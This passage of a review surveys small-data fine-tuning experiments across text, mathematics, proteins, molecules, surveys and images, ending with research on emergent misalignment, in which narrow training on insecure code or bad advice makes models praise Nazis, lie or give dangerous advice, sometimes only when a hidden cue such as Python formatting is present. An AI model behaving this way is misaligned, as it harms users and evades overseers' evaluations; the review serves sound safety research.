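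$$p' = (1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}_l, \qquad \alpha = \frac{p_{\max} - p_l + \tau}{1 + p_{\max} - p_l}$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_l$ puts all the probability on $l$, $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the original model's most likely word, and $\tau$ is the margin by which $l$ should lead. Suppose the original model gives "contract" 50% and the correct next word, "tort", 10%. With a margin of 25 percentage points, $\alpha$ is 0.46, and the new target gives "tort" 52% and "contract" 27%. As in the haiku example, all words except "tort" keep their relative proportions. If the correct word was already the most likely, the method raises its probability by 25 points, up to 100%.

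The table compares methods on legal text with the same model. Replay means filling half of each training batch with general text.

| Method | Fall in perplexity on legal text | Rise in perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.9% | 0.9% |
| Low-rank adapter | 9.8% | 1.3% |
| Minifinetuning | 13.6% | 0.3% |
| Replay | 14.5% | 0.1% |

Replay balanced learning and forgetting better than minifinetuning, but it requires suitable general text. The low-rank adapter learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more, although developers often choose adapters partly to limit forgetting.

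Belcak and colleagues also varied the amount of medical text from about 500 to 4,000 articles, using a model with 270 million parameters. With 500 articles, a few hundred updates of ordinary fine-tuning were enough to make the model worse at predicting medical text than it had been at the start. The full run of 1,000 updates was about 30 passes over the articles. Minifinetuning kept some of its improvement to the end. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning earlier would also have avoided much of the damage. The figures in the table come from the best point in each run.

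### Reasoning from a few hundred worked solutions

Small sets can also produce large gains in mathematics. In *LIMO* (2025), Ye, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 817 problems with long worked solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME, a difficult high-school competition, and 94.8% on MATH, a broader set of competition problems. Earlier fine-tuned models had scored 6.5% and 59.2% with about 100 times as much data. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 1,000 questions and worked solutions from a Gemini model. After 26 minutes of training, the model matched or beat OpenAI's o1-preview on several benchmarks.

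Ye and colleagues propose that the number of examples needed depends on how much the model already knows and how well the examples show it how to use that knowledge, and that the difficulty of the task matters much less. Their results are consistent with this idea but don't test it on its own, because the earlier models differed in more than the number of examples. They also searched tens of millions of candidates to find the 817 problems, using several other models to discard those that were too easy. In the 1,000-question experiment, the starting model had already been through instruction training, so the result may not be due to pretraining alone.

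A small dataset may not need highly selected examples. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, drew examples at random from a larger collection of worked solutions, kept the number of weight updates at 51,200, and varied how often the model saw each example. After one pass over 51,200 examples, Olmo3-7B averaged 17.2% on two years of AIME problems and a graduate-level science test. After 128 passes over 400 examples, it averaged 38.4%.

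Much of this gain may come from the model learning to finish its answers, since an answer that breaks off before its conclusion can't be correct. After a single pass over the large set, the model completed only 24% of its answers before reaching the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller one.

The content of the solutions seems to matter little. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained on 400 solutions that reached the wrong answer, the model scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.3% for correct solutions. They suggest that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could make them more useful. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), which used fewer than 17,000 examples, found that breaking the logical order of the steps did more harm than changing the content of individual steps. Length also matters, but *Supervised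 Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that disagree on the best length. Some favour longer solutions, while one finds that accuracy peaks at an intermediate length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models.

More examples still helped when the model saw each one often enough. In another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues, increasing the number of examples from 400 to 1,600, with 16 passes over each set, raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%, but also required four times as many updates. Too much repetition could lower the score. With the total number of updates fixed, Qwen3-4B scored 29.1% with eight passes but only 12.4% with 128.

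*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* advises developers to use any fresh examples they have before repeating old ones. The advice seems to contradict these results because it is based on a different measure, the loss on held-out text. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, that loss kept rising even as scores improved. A model can therefore get worse at predicting how other solutions are worded while getting better at reaching the right answer. Repetition is riskier when the wording itself is the goal, as in the medical experiment.

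### Arithmetic without zero

Large models have seen plenty of casual conversation, legal text and worked mathematics in pretraining. To study something absent from earlier training, *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) used models that had never done arithmetic with zero. The researchers pretrained a 124-million-parameter network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text with no mathematical symbols and most numbers written as words. They then trained it on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each with two to four single-digit numbers. Zero never appeared in a question or as a complete answer.

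The model had no examples of zero as a number. It was still trained to write the symbol "0" in answers such as 10, and the pretraining text could also contain words such as "nothing".

With no problems involving zero in its arithmetic training, the model failed to generalise to them. Two public models with 1 billion parameters also failed, although they had seen arithmetic in pretraining; they had to learn these problems with new symbols. The researchers then included 1 to 1,024 zero problems among the 10,000 training problems and repeated the arithmetic training from the start. The smaller model solved more than 60% of new zero problems after training with 64 examples of them, and more than 90% with 1,024. A network without language pretraining needed about twice as many zero problems to reach the same accuracy.

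The 64 examples were part of the arithmetic training from the start, and the model made about 160 passes over the full set. The result shows how many distinct examples the concept required when the model trained on each one many times alongside thousands of related problems. Fine-tuning a finished model on the 64 alone might produce a different result.

When the researchers left out other digits in turn, nine was also hard, like zero, and the middle digits were easier. They suggest that the network can fill a gap between familiar numbers better than it can go beyond their range.

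The rule for adding zero is very short (the other number stays the same), yet the model needed hundreds of examples to apply it reliably. So a behaviour that takes few bits to describe can still take many examples to learn. The exact numbers probably don't apply to today's much larger models, which may have more related knowledge to build on.

### New facts from a small corpus

New facts are hard to learn from a small corpus because learning one fact usually helps little with learning the next. Each conversational answer reinforces the same style, but a manual may give the correct pressure for a valve only once. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) identify this lack of repetition as a problem for continued pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the words of the new documents.

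A common remedy is to have a language model restate the same facts in many ways. *SPA* (2026) expands a small collection of documents this way into a much larger synthetic one before training. A small corpus may therefore provide enough information, but the model trains on far more text than the corpus contains.

Writing extra training text, such as paraphrases, takes a lot of computation and usually a powerful model. Pulivarthi and colleagues propose randomly corrupting the input text during training, which takes less computation and gives the model a different version of each document on every pass. This improved on ordinary continued pretraining across several datasets and model families, and it reduces the need for paraphrases.

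Training on questions and answers can be more direct, and Raghavendra and colleagues used it to teach a model about 100 news events. But a company with a manual usually doesn't know what questions its users will ask.

### Tens, thousands or more

In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) compared the broadest range of tasks. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 30 classification and question-answering tasks from fields such as law, medicine and finance, with 50 to 5,000 examples of each. Some tasks improved with only 50 examples, while others barely improved until the set was much larger. Performance generally levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning did not reliably indicate how many examples a task would need.

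A better predictor was whether different examples would change the weights in similar ways. Je and Raffel took 32 labelled examples from those the model was least confident about, computed the direction in which each would move the weights, and measured how similar the directions were. Tasks with more similar directions tended to need fewer examples, with a rank correlation of 0.675. This may also explain why a model can learn a style from so few examples but needs so many to learn facts, although Je and Raffel didn't test that comparison.

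Together, these experiments suggest the following rough ranges for distinct examples, not counting repeated passes.

| Examples | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Tens to about 100 | Answer format, a simple tone of voice, positions on familiar topics |
| Hundreds to about 1,000 | Long worked reasoning in a model that already knows the subject |
| Hundreds to several thousand | Harder specialised tasks, the language of a technical field, a simple concept missing from earlier training |
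| No fixed number; grows with the material | New facts, usually with many restatements of each |

The ranges are least certain at the lower end, because few experiments tried sets small enough to fail. They also apply only to tests that resemble the training examples. In the questionnaire experiment, training changed all three models' ratings by about two points, but it substantially changed only one model's behaviour in other settings.

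## Experiments that try to match a whole target distribution

A model can have the right tone or reach the right answer and still produce too narrow a range of outputs. Some developers also need the right proportions, for example stories in which half of the lawyers are women, or new molecules as varied as known antibiotics. Researchers have tried to match such targets with anything from a single stated number to ten photographs.

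### How precisely a small set defines the target

A curated set gives only an estimate of the target's proportions. If a share $p$ of the target has some feature, the share in a random sample of $n$ items has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a 50% share and 100 items, that is 5 percentage points, so a model that reproduces the sample's proportions exactly will typically differ from the target by about that much. Rare types may not appear in the sample.

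| Items in the curated set | Standard error of a 50% share (points) | Standard error of a 10% share (points) | Chance that a type making up 1% of the target is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 90% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 37% |
| 174 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 | below 0.01% |

These figures assume random sampling, and any error from the curators' preferences doesn't shrink as the set grows. A developer who can state the required share directly, such as half women and half men, avoids both problems.

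### Two ways to impose required averages

Smith and colleagues start from a list of features and a required average for each. The nearest distribution that meets the requirements is a tilted version of the base distribution, and they developed two training methods that approach it. Their penalty method minimises

$$\big\|\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(x)] - h^*\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{base}})$$

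where $h(x)$ gives the features of an output, $h^*$ the required averages and $\lambda$ the cost of moving away from the base model.

In each round, the program draws a batch of outputs from the current model and compares their average features with the requirement. It then raises the probability of outputs that would bring the averages closer and lowers the probability of the others, making larger changes when the gap is larger. For example, if 18% of stories about a lawyer have a female lawyer and the requirement is 50%, the program raises the probability of those stories sharply at first, then more gently as their share approaches 50%. Even a perfectly balanced model would miss 50% by about 5 points in a batch of 100 stories by chance, so the method subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would produce.

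The KL term makes the model stop short of the requirement. If a feature starts at 50% and has to reach 80%, the best solutions for a model that could represent any distribution would be as follows.

| λ | Share reached | KL(new‖base), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 75% | 0.13 |
| 0.01 | 79% | 0.18 |
| Requirement met exactly | 80% | 0.19 |

Plotting the remaining error against the KL divergence from the base model gives a trade-off curve. Comparing two methods at a single setting can be misleading, because one may reach a lower error only by moving farther from the base model.

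The reward method estimates the tilts before training starts. It draws a large sample from the base model and finds the tilts that reweight this sample to the required averages. Each output's reward is the sum of its features multiplied by their tilts, and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trains the model on that reward. In the lawyer example, the odds of a female lawyer have to rise by a factor of about 4.6, so a story with one earns a reward of 1.52. Training subtracts the logarithm of the story's density ratio from its reward. At a share of 50%, this leaves 1.52 − ln(0.5/0.18) ≈ 0.49 for stories with female lawyers and 0 − ln(0.5/0.82) ≈ 0.49 for the others. Because all stories now score the same, the share stays at 50%.

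The reward method has no $\lambda$ to tune, but any error in the estimated tilts carries over to the final model. The penalty method measures the gap again in every batch, so it can correct errors during training.

### Rare types and many requirements

Smith and colleagues first tested both methods on a simulated diffusion model whose outputs fell into known clusters. Both methods accurately raised a cluster's share from 50% to 80%. Halving the share of a rare cluster was harder. With batches of 100, they removed 80–90% of the error when the cluster started at 1%, but only about 50% when it started at 0.1% and so appeared in only about one batch in ten. In a separate test, raising a cluster from 0.1% to 80% worked well, probably because the cluster appears more often as its share grows.

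When many independent features each had to rise from 50% to 80%, the penalty method removed most of the error with up to 1,000 features. The reward method usually failed beyond about 30, which is where estimating the tilts from base samples breaks down. It still did worse than the penalty method when the researchers supplied the exact tilts, so bad estimates don't fully explain its weakness.

The nearest distribution that meets 1,000 such requirements is 193 nats from the base. By the exp(KL) rule, reweighting would need about 10⁸⁴ base samples to represent it, so selecting from the base model's outputs could not reach it. Training with batches of 10,000 got most of the way there, although it moved the model farther from the base than necessary.

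### Proteins, animals and children's stories

The protein generator Genie 2 produces mostly alpha-helices (coiled segments) and few beta-strands (flat ones), while natural proteins have both in many combinations. Smith and colleagues described the natural mix with 99 averages that a generator's output had to match. The penalty method reduced the distance from this mix, measured by KL divergence in both directions, nearly fivefold for Genie 2 and about twofold for a second generator, ESM3. The reward method, which used only 15 averages, reduced it by a factor of 2 for Genie 2 and 1.6 for ESM3.

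The adapted models' proteins failed a check for physical plausibility more often than the original models' did, but simpler ways to add variety led to much higher failure rates. Raising the sampling noise in Genie 2 gave a failure rate of 74%, compared with 14% after training. Raising the temperature in ESM3 gave a failure rate of 97%.

An image model generating wild animals produced lions 36% of the time, and foxes and wolves together less than 7%. Smith and colleagues set a target of equal shares for six animals and used another AI model to label each picture. The penalty method cut the total share in the wrong categories from 31% to 10%, but about 8% of the new pictures showed animals outside the wildlife class, and others blended several animals. Image quality also fell, with FID rising from 15.9 to 21.0 even when measured against a balanced set of real photographs. The reward method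 stayed close to the base model and failed to fix the proportions.

For text, they trained a small adapter on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to balance the sex of characters in several professions. Asking for balance in the prompt had helped but left a substantial imbalance. Both training methods reduced the imbalance. The penalty method left less than a third as much as an earlier technique, though it moved the model farther from the base. Among six professions absent from the training prompts, four became significantly more balanced and two became less balanced. A model can therefore learn the right proportions for its training prompts without learning a general rule of balance.

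### Comparing distributions instead of averages

Averages can't fully describe a distribution. If every protein is half helix, the average is the same as for an even mix of proteins that are all helix and proteins with none. Diamant and Trippe extended the penalty method by replacing the gap between averages with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares pairs of items. A function called a kernel, $k$, scores how similar two items are. For generated items $y, y'$ and target items $z, z'$,

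$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]$$

Suppose the similarity is 1 for two items of the same type and 0 otherwise. The target is 80% type A and 20% type B, and the model makes equal numbers of each. Two generated items match 50% of the time, a generated item matches a target item 50% of the time, and two target items match 68% of the time. The squared MMD is 0.5 − 1 + 0.68 = 0.18. It would be zero if the model also made 80% type A and 20% type B. With a suitable kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two feature distributions are identical.

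During training, an output gains probability if it resembles the target items more than it resembles the rest of its batch, so training doesn't favor repeating the same good item. The kernel method needs only the features of the target items, which can come from any program, including one that gives yes-or-no answers.

On the Genie 2 protein task, the kernel method left about half as much mismatch as the original penalty method, and it left less at every distance from the base model that Diamant and Trippe tested. Their best result came from giving the first term of the MMD a quarter of its usual weight. However, reducing this weight can narrow the distribution. In the simple case of separate types, even halving it would turn a target of 60%, 30% and 10% into 80%, 20% and 0%, so a lower weight is a risky default when rare types matter.

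They also adapted a DNA generator to produce sequences with realistic activity in different cell types, using at most 256 target sequences for each of 47 conditions. The match improved on held-out sequences for most conditions, so the improvement wasn't just overfitting to the training targets. However, the activity levels were a model's predictions, not laboratory measurements.

### The antibiotics experiment

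The 174 known antibiotics in Diamant and Trippe's test are the closest thing in these experiments to an ordinary small curated dataset. The base model has one million parameters, was pretrained on 1.3 million drug-like molecules, and generates each molecule as a sequence of atoms and bonds.

The researchers compared molecules in three ways. Fingerprints record which small chemical fragments a molecule contains, as 256 yes-or-no entries. Scaffolds describe how a molecule's rings and links are arranged, ignoring which atoms they contain. Descriptors are eleven general properties, such as weight and solubility in fat. For the kernel method, the researchers trained on one of these at a time. For direct fine-tuning, they trained on the complete antibiotics, with the same kind of KL penalty. A third method matched only the average fingerprint.

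They ran each method with five penalty strengths to trace its trade-off curve. For fingerprints, the kernel method matched the target more closely than the other two at a given distance from the base. The table compares the methods at a KL divergence of 25 nats, using values estimated from neighbouring points on each curve. Lower values mean a closer match, and each column has its own scale.

| Method | Fingerprint mismatch | Scaffold mismatch | Descriptor mismatch | Valid molecules |
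|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.036 | 0.24 | 1.1 | 87% |
| Direct fine-tuning | 0.007 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 67% |
| Average fingerprint only | 0.014 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 92% |
| Kernel method on fingerprints | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.15 | 95% |
| Kernel method on scaffolds | 0.038 | 0.028 | 1.2 | 98% |
| Kernel method on descriptors | 0.024 | 0.13 | 0.027 | 96% |

Direct fine-tuning came close to the antibiotics on all three measures, but a third of its outputs were not chemically possible molecules. The fingerprint scores covered only valid molecules, so they don't reflect this failure. The kernel method matched fingerprints slightly better and made more valid molecules than the base model did.

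Part of that advantage comes from extra information. Diamant and Trippe gave every invalid molecule a default set of features very unlike an antibiotic's, which taught the model to avoid invalid molecules. Direct fine-tuning used only valid examples, so it lacked this signal. Stopping it earlier might also have kept more of its molecules valid. In another test, they reduced the kernel method to matching averages but kept its technique for reducing noise in the training signal. This version still beat the earlier method for matching averages, so not all of the improvement comes from comparing whole distributions.

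The kernel method also depends on choosing the right features. Training it on scaffolds did not bring the fingerprints or descriptors closer to those of antibiotics. Direct fine-tuning doesn't require choosing features, and it matched the descriptors much better than the kernel method trained on fingerprints did.

More than 98% of the molecules from each kernel-trained model were different from one another. Since there were only 174 antibiotics to copy, the models can't have been copying on a large scale. The experiment didn't test whether the new molecules would kill bacteria.

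### Survey answers

Opinion surveys are an unusually direct target because they record what share of each group chose each answer. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Each prompt named a group, such as people living in the South, and asked a multiple-choice question. The loss was the KL divergence of the group's answers from the model's probabilities for the options. This trains the model to match the whole split of opinion, whereas training on only the most popular answer would push that answer's probability towards 100%.

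Combining questions and groups gave about 70,000 training examples, far more than most curated sets. Each example also summarises the answers of many people, so it has much less sampling error than one person's answer.

The researchers scored the models by Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move along the answer scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving probability from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" therefore adds less to the distance than moving it to "very unlikely". They also estimated a lower bound for this distance by comparing random samples of the human respondents with the full group.

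| Distance from human answers, on new topics | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every option | 0.178 | 0.178 | 0.178 |
| Best prompt without fine-tuning | 0.173 | 0.153 | 0.138 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.106 | 0.096 | 0.094 |
| Floor from sampling respondents | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Without fine-tuning, the smallest model was barely better than giving every option the same probability. Fine-tuning closed 41–47% of the gap between the best prompt's error and the lowest achievable error. On a survey by another institution, it closed about half of the gap for the smallest and largest models. This is strong evidence that models can learn to predict proportions for new questions, but more than half of the avoidable error remained on new topics.

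A model can also score well on average while understating the differences between groups. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) trained models on country-level survey answers. The answers from every model tested, fine-tuned or not, varied less between countries than people's answers did, and the researchers advise against replacing surveys with such models for now.

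### Adapting an image model to ten pictures

Ten pictures can show a style, but they give very little information about how common each feature is in the target distribution. In the usual test, researchers adapt a model trained on 70,000 photographs of faces to ten pictures of, for example, babies. They compute the FID between the adapted model's output and a larger set of real pictures that the model hasn't seen. They measure diversity separately with Intra-LPIPS, which assigns each generated picture to the most similar of the ten originals and measures how much the pictures in each group differ from one another. A model that only copied the originals would score zero.

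In *Few-Shot Image Generation by Conditional Relaxing Diffusion Inversion*, Cao and Gong (2024) leave the model's weights unchanged. For each of the ten pictures, they learn a guidance signal that steers the removal of noise towards that picture. They then change the signal at random to produce variations.

*Uni-DAD* (Bahram, Desbos and colleagues, 2025) trains a new generator with guidance from the original face model and a copy of it fine-tuned on the ten pictures. Another network learns to tell generated pictures from those ten, and the generator learns to fool it. The original face model helps preserve variety in pose, background and expression. The table gives the FID, followed by the diversity score.

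| Method | Babies | Faces with sunglasses | Faces in artworks | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.1 / 0.32 | 37.9 / 0.48 | 73.0 / 0.45 | 61.6 / 0.42 |
| Guidance with unchanged weights | 48.5 / 0.52 | 24.6 / 0.50 | 121.4 / 0.41 | 221.0 / 0.51 |
| New generator, guided by the face model only | 47.4 / 0.45 | 22.6 / 0.51 | 72.2 / 0.42 | 199.9 / 0.40 |
| New generator, guided by both models | 45.1 / 0.46 | 24.5 / 0.54 | 58.1 / 0.36 | 55.3 / 0.36 |

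For babies and sunglasses, relying on the face model improved both scores compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Its 70,000 training photographs probably already included many such faces, so the ten pictures were mainly needed to select them. For cats, by contrast, the model with unchanged weights had a high diversity score but an FID of 221, which means its pictures looked little like real cats and their variety did not help match the target. Cao and Gong found a similar limit when they tried to reconstruct bedrooms with a face model and failed even with the strongest guidance.

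The scores are somewhat optimistic because, for each model they trained, Bahram and colleagues selected the version with the best FID. They also varied the number of pictures. For babies, their method's FID fell from 90 with one picture to 53 with five and 45 with ten. For artworks, it fell from 90 to 84 and then 58, so most of the improvement came from going from five pictures to ten.

A model can lose much of its diversity while its quality scores barely change. In another test, Bahram and colleagues fine-tuned a model on four to six photographs of one subject, such as a particular cat, and then trained a faster, single-step model to imitate it. The pictures resembled the subject almost as well as before (0.57 compared with 0.58), but the diversity among pictures for the same prompt fell from 0.67 to 0.22.

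### Why small sets lead to copying

Diffusion models tend to copy their training images when they fit a small set too well. For a finite set of images, the best possible denoiser predicts a weighted average of the training images, giving the most weight to those nearest the noisy input. As the noise decreases, one image comes to dominate the average, so a model that minimised its loss perfectly could only produce copies of its training images.

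In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on different numbers of small photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if a copy-detection network scored its similarity to any training image above 0.6. When the training set was small relative to the network's capacity, the networks came close to the theoretical solution and reproduced their training images. With enough training images, they produced new ones instead.

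A fine-tuned network starts with the advantage of having learned from many other images, but long training on only ten pictures can erase it. He, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Few-Shot Generative Model Adaption via Identity Injection and Preservation* that common adaptation methods work with about 100 images, but with ten they copy flaws from the training pictures and lose variety. To address this, they take the style from the ten pictures and the content from the base model.

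This remedy assumes that the target varies in the same ways as the base model's outputs. That is reasonable for turning photographs of faces into sketches, but ten pictures are too few to confirm it. The diversity score therefore mostly measures how much of the base model's variety survived adaptation, and is weak evidence of whether the proportions match the target's.

### Drift on unrelated prompts

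A model can match its new target but get worse at everything else. *Source-Prior-Driven Selective Adaptation for Efficient Diffusion Model Finetuning* (2026), or the selective adaptation study, therefore scores adapted models on both the new and original images. For the new images, it uses a version of MMD that suits small samples better than FID does.

Laria, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Open-World Forgetting in Generative Image Model Customization*, measured how far the damage from fine-tuning spreads. For each of ten subjects, such as a lamp or a dog, they fine-tuned a general image model on five pictures. They then used each model as a classifier by checking which label best helped it remove noise from a photograph. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy fell from 81.6% to 75.9%. On a set of flower photographs, accuracy fell by 3.4 points overall but by 64 points for the worst-affected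 class.

Colours and backgrounds changed too, even when the model still drew the right object. To measure ordinary variation, Laria and colleagues compared two sets of images from the original model that differed only in their random starting noise. The fine-tuned models' images differed from the original model's by more than these two sets differed from each other. The change was larger for subjects closely related to the one in the five pictures.

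The standard training method already included general pictures of the same kind of subject to limit forgetting. Laria and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions on those pictures. CIFAR-10 accuracy recovered to 81.0%, and the model learned the new subject just as well. But the worst-affected flower class still lost 42 points, so preserving the model's predictions for one kind of subject only partly protected the others.

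## Experiments on change outside the curated data

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one subject can change its answers on any other. For a single small update, the size of the change has a simple formula. If training takes a step of size $\eta$ to make a curated answer $x$ more likely, the log-probability of any other answer $y$ changes by about

$$\Delta \ln p(y) \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \ln p(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln p(y)$$

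Each $\nabla_\theta \ln p$ is the direction of weight change that makes that answer more likely fastest. If the two directions are similar, $y$ becomes more likely too, and if they are at right angles, its probability stays about the same. The subject of the two answers matters only through its effect on these directions. An answer about databases and an answer about medicine can have similar directions, for example because both are short or both mislead the reader.

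### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The training set contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that had a security flaw. The examples included no requests for flawed code and no warnings about the flaws (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). After training, the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice.

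Betley and colleagues used two main controls. One was a matched set of 6,000 secure answers, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reuses. In the other, users asked for insecure code for educational purposes. Neither control produced misalignment on the standard test questions.

Those open-ended questions include what the model would do as ruler of the world. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of the typical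 effect, because picking questions by their answers inflates the rate.

*Follow the Gradient* provides some evidence for the mechanism in the formula. The insecure-code examples had weight directions more similar to those of the broadly misaligned answers than the secure-code examples did.

The mixture account of fine-tuning suggests why the change spreads so far. At least two behaviours fit the training examples: a narrow one, writing insecure code only, and a broad one, giving harmful answers of every kind. If both fit equally well, the examples can't change their relative odds. If the broad behaviour was ten times as likely as the narrow one after pretraining, it stays that way however many insecure programs the developer adds. When the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, ordinary helpfulness also fits.

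*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support for this view. The researchers produced the effect with reinforcement learning by rewarding incorrect answers. Since rewards carry so little information, the researchers suggest that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. They also linked the behaviour to specific features inside the model.

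The spread is uneven, however. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 test prompts lay from the training prompts in the original model's internal representation. Prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, so distance probably predicts the answer to any single prompt less well than this figure suggests.

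The format of the training examples also matters. When Li and colleagues put the same content into a different format, such as by rewriting bad medical advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Format should have mattered much less if the model had simply become malicious everywhere.

### How much flawed data it takes

Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of these subjects made it broadly misaligned on 44 test prompts, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

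They then mixed correct and incorrect answers in different proportions. Broad misalignment appeared when somewhere between 25% and 75% of the answers were incorrect, which would be 1,500 to 4,500 answers in a set of 6,000.

Far fewer examples are enough when the set contains no correct answers. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers were then misaligned. A random 5% of the data, or 295 examples, had a slightly larger effect than the full set. One percent, or 59 examples, had little effect in a single pass. When the researchers repeated the examples to keep the number of updates constant, the 1% with the highest estimated influence recovered most of the effect, while the 1% with the lowest barely raised the rate of misaligned answers.

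The proportion of flawed data therefore seems to matter more than the number of flawed examples, at least once there are more than a few hundred of them. This fits the mixture account, in which every correct answer counts against the behaviour of always giving bad advice.

Flawed examples also differ in their effect. Removing the most influential 20% of the career advice lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, but removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing only some of the bad examples could therefore make the problem worse.

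The effect also depends on how thoroughly the model learns the data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared training loss with misalignment across several models and datasets. In most cases, misalignment grew logarithmically as the loss fell, so each halving of the loss added about the same amount of misalignment. They also tried several learning-rate schedules when training on risky financial advice, but none let the model learn the advice equally well with much less misalignment.

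Schreiber and Goldstein are more optimistic about separating task learning from misalignment. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved a copy every few updates. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task before any misalignment was detectable. In five of those seven runs, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the task performance.

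The two results may be compatible. A model's loss on the exact wording can keep falling after it has learned to write insecure code almost every time, and misalignment could grow during that later stage. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a saved copy as safe if it did not differ significantly from one trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small increase in misalignment.

Only two of their 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Smaller models can also become misaligned. Paulo and colleagues found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with only 1 billion parameters. Insecure code seems to be a relatively weak trigger, perhaps because its format is so different from that of the test questions.

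### Misalignment that appears only in some contexts

Training sets rarely consist entirely of flawed examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic substitute for full training, and that experiments should mix in benign data. Dubiński and colleagues tested such a mixture and found that it can hide the misalignment without removing it.

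They mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the eight standard questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction resembles the coding examples but doesn't ask for anything harmful.

| Misaligned answers | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
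|---|---|---|
| No instruction, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| Python instruction, 20% insecure code | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| Python instruction, 90% insecure code | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained when the instruction was present, even with only 5% insecure code in the data. The overall misalignment rate rose with the proportion of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate proportion and then fell. Runs with different random seeds showed the same pattern, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

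The subject of a question can also act as a cue. In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was normal. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make quick money in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

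The benign examples rule out harmful behaviour in general, but not in contexts that look like the flawed examples. A model that behaves well in conversation and badly around code fits the whole training set. This also explains why the 25–75% threshold doesn't apply to these experiments. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect advice, which the model couldn't easily separate by format. Conversations and code are easy to tell apart, and 10% conversation was enough to make the model look aligned on conversational questions.

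An average over ordinary prompts misses this kind of change because the cue is rare. If a fraction $q$ of prompts contains the cue, the average rate is

$$\bar r = q\, r_{\text{cue}} + (1-q)\, r_{\text{other}}$$

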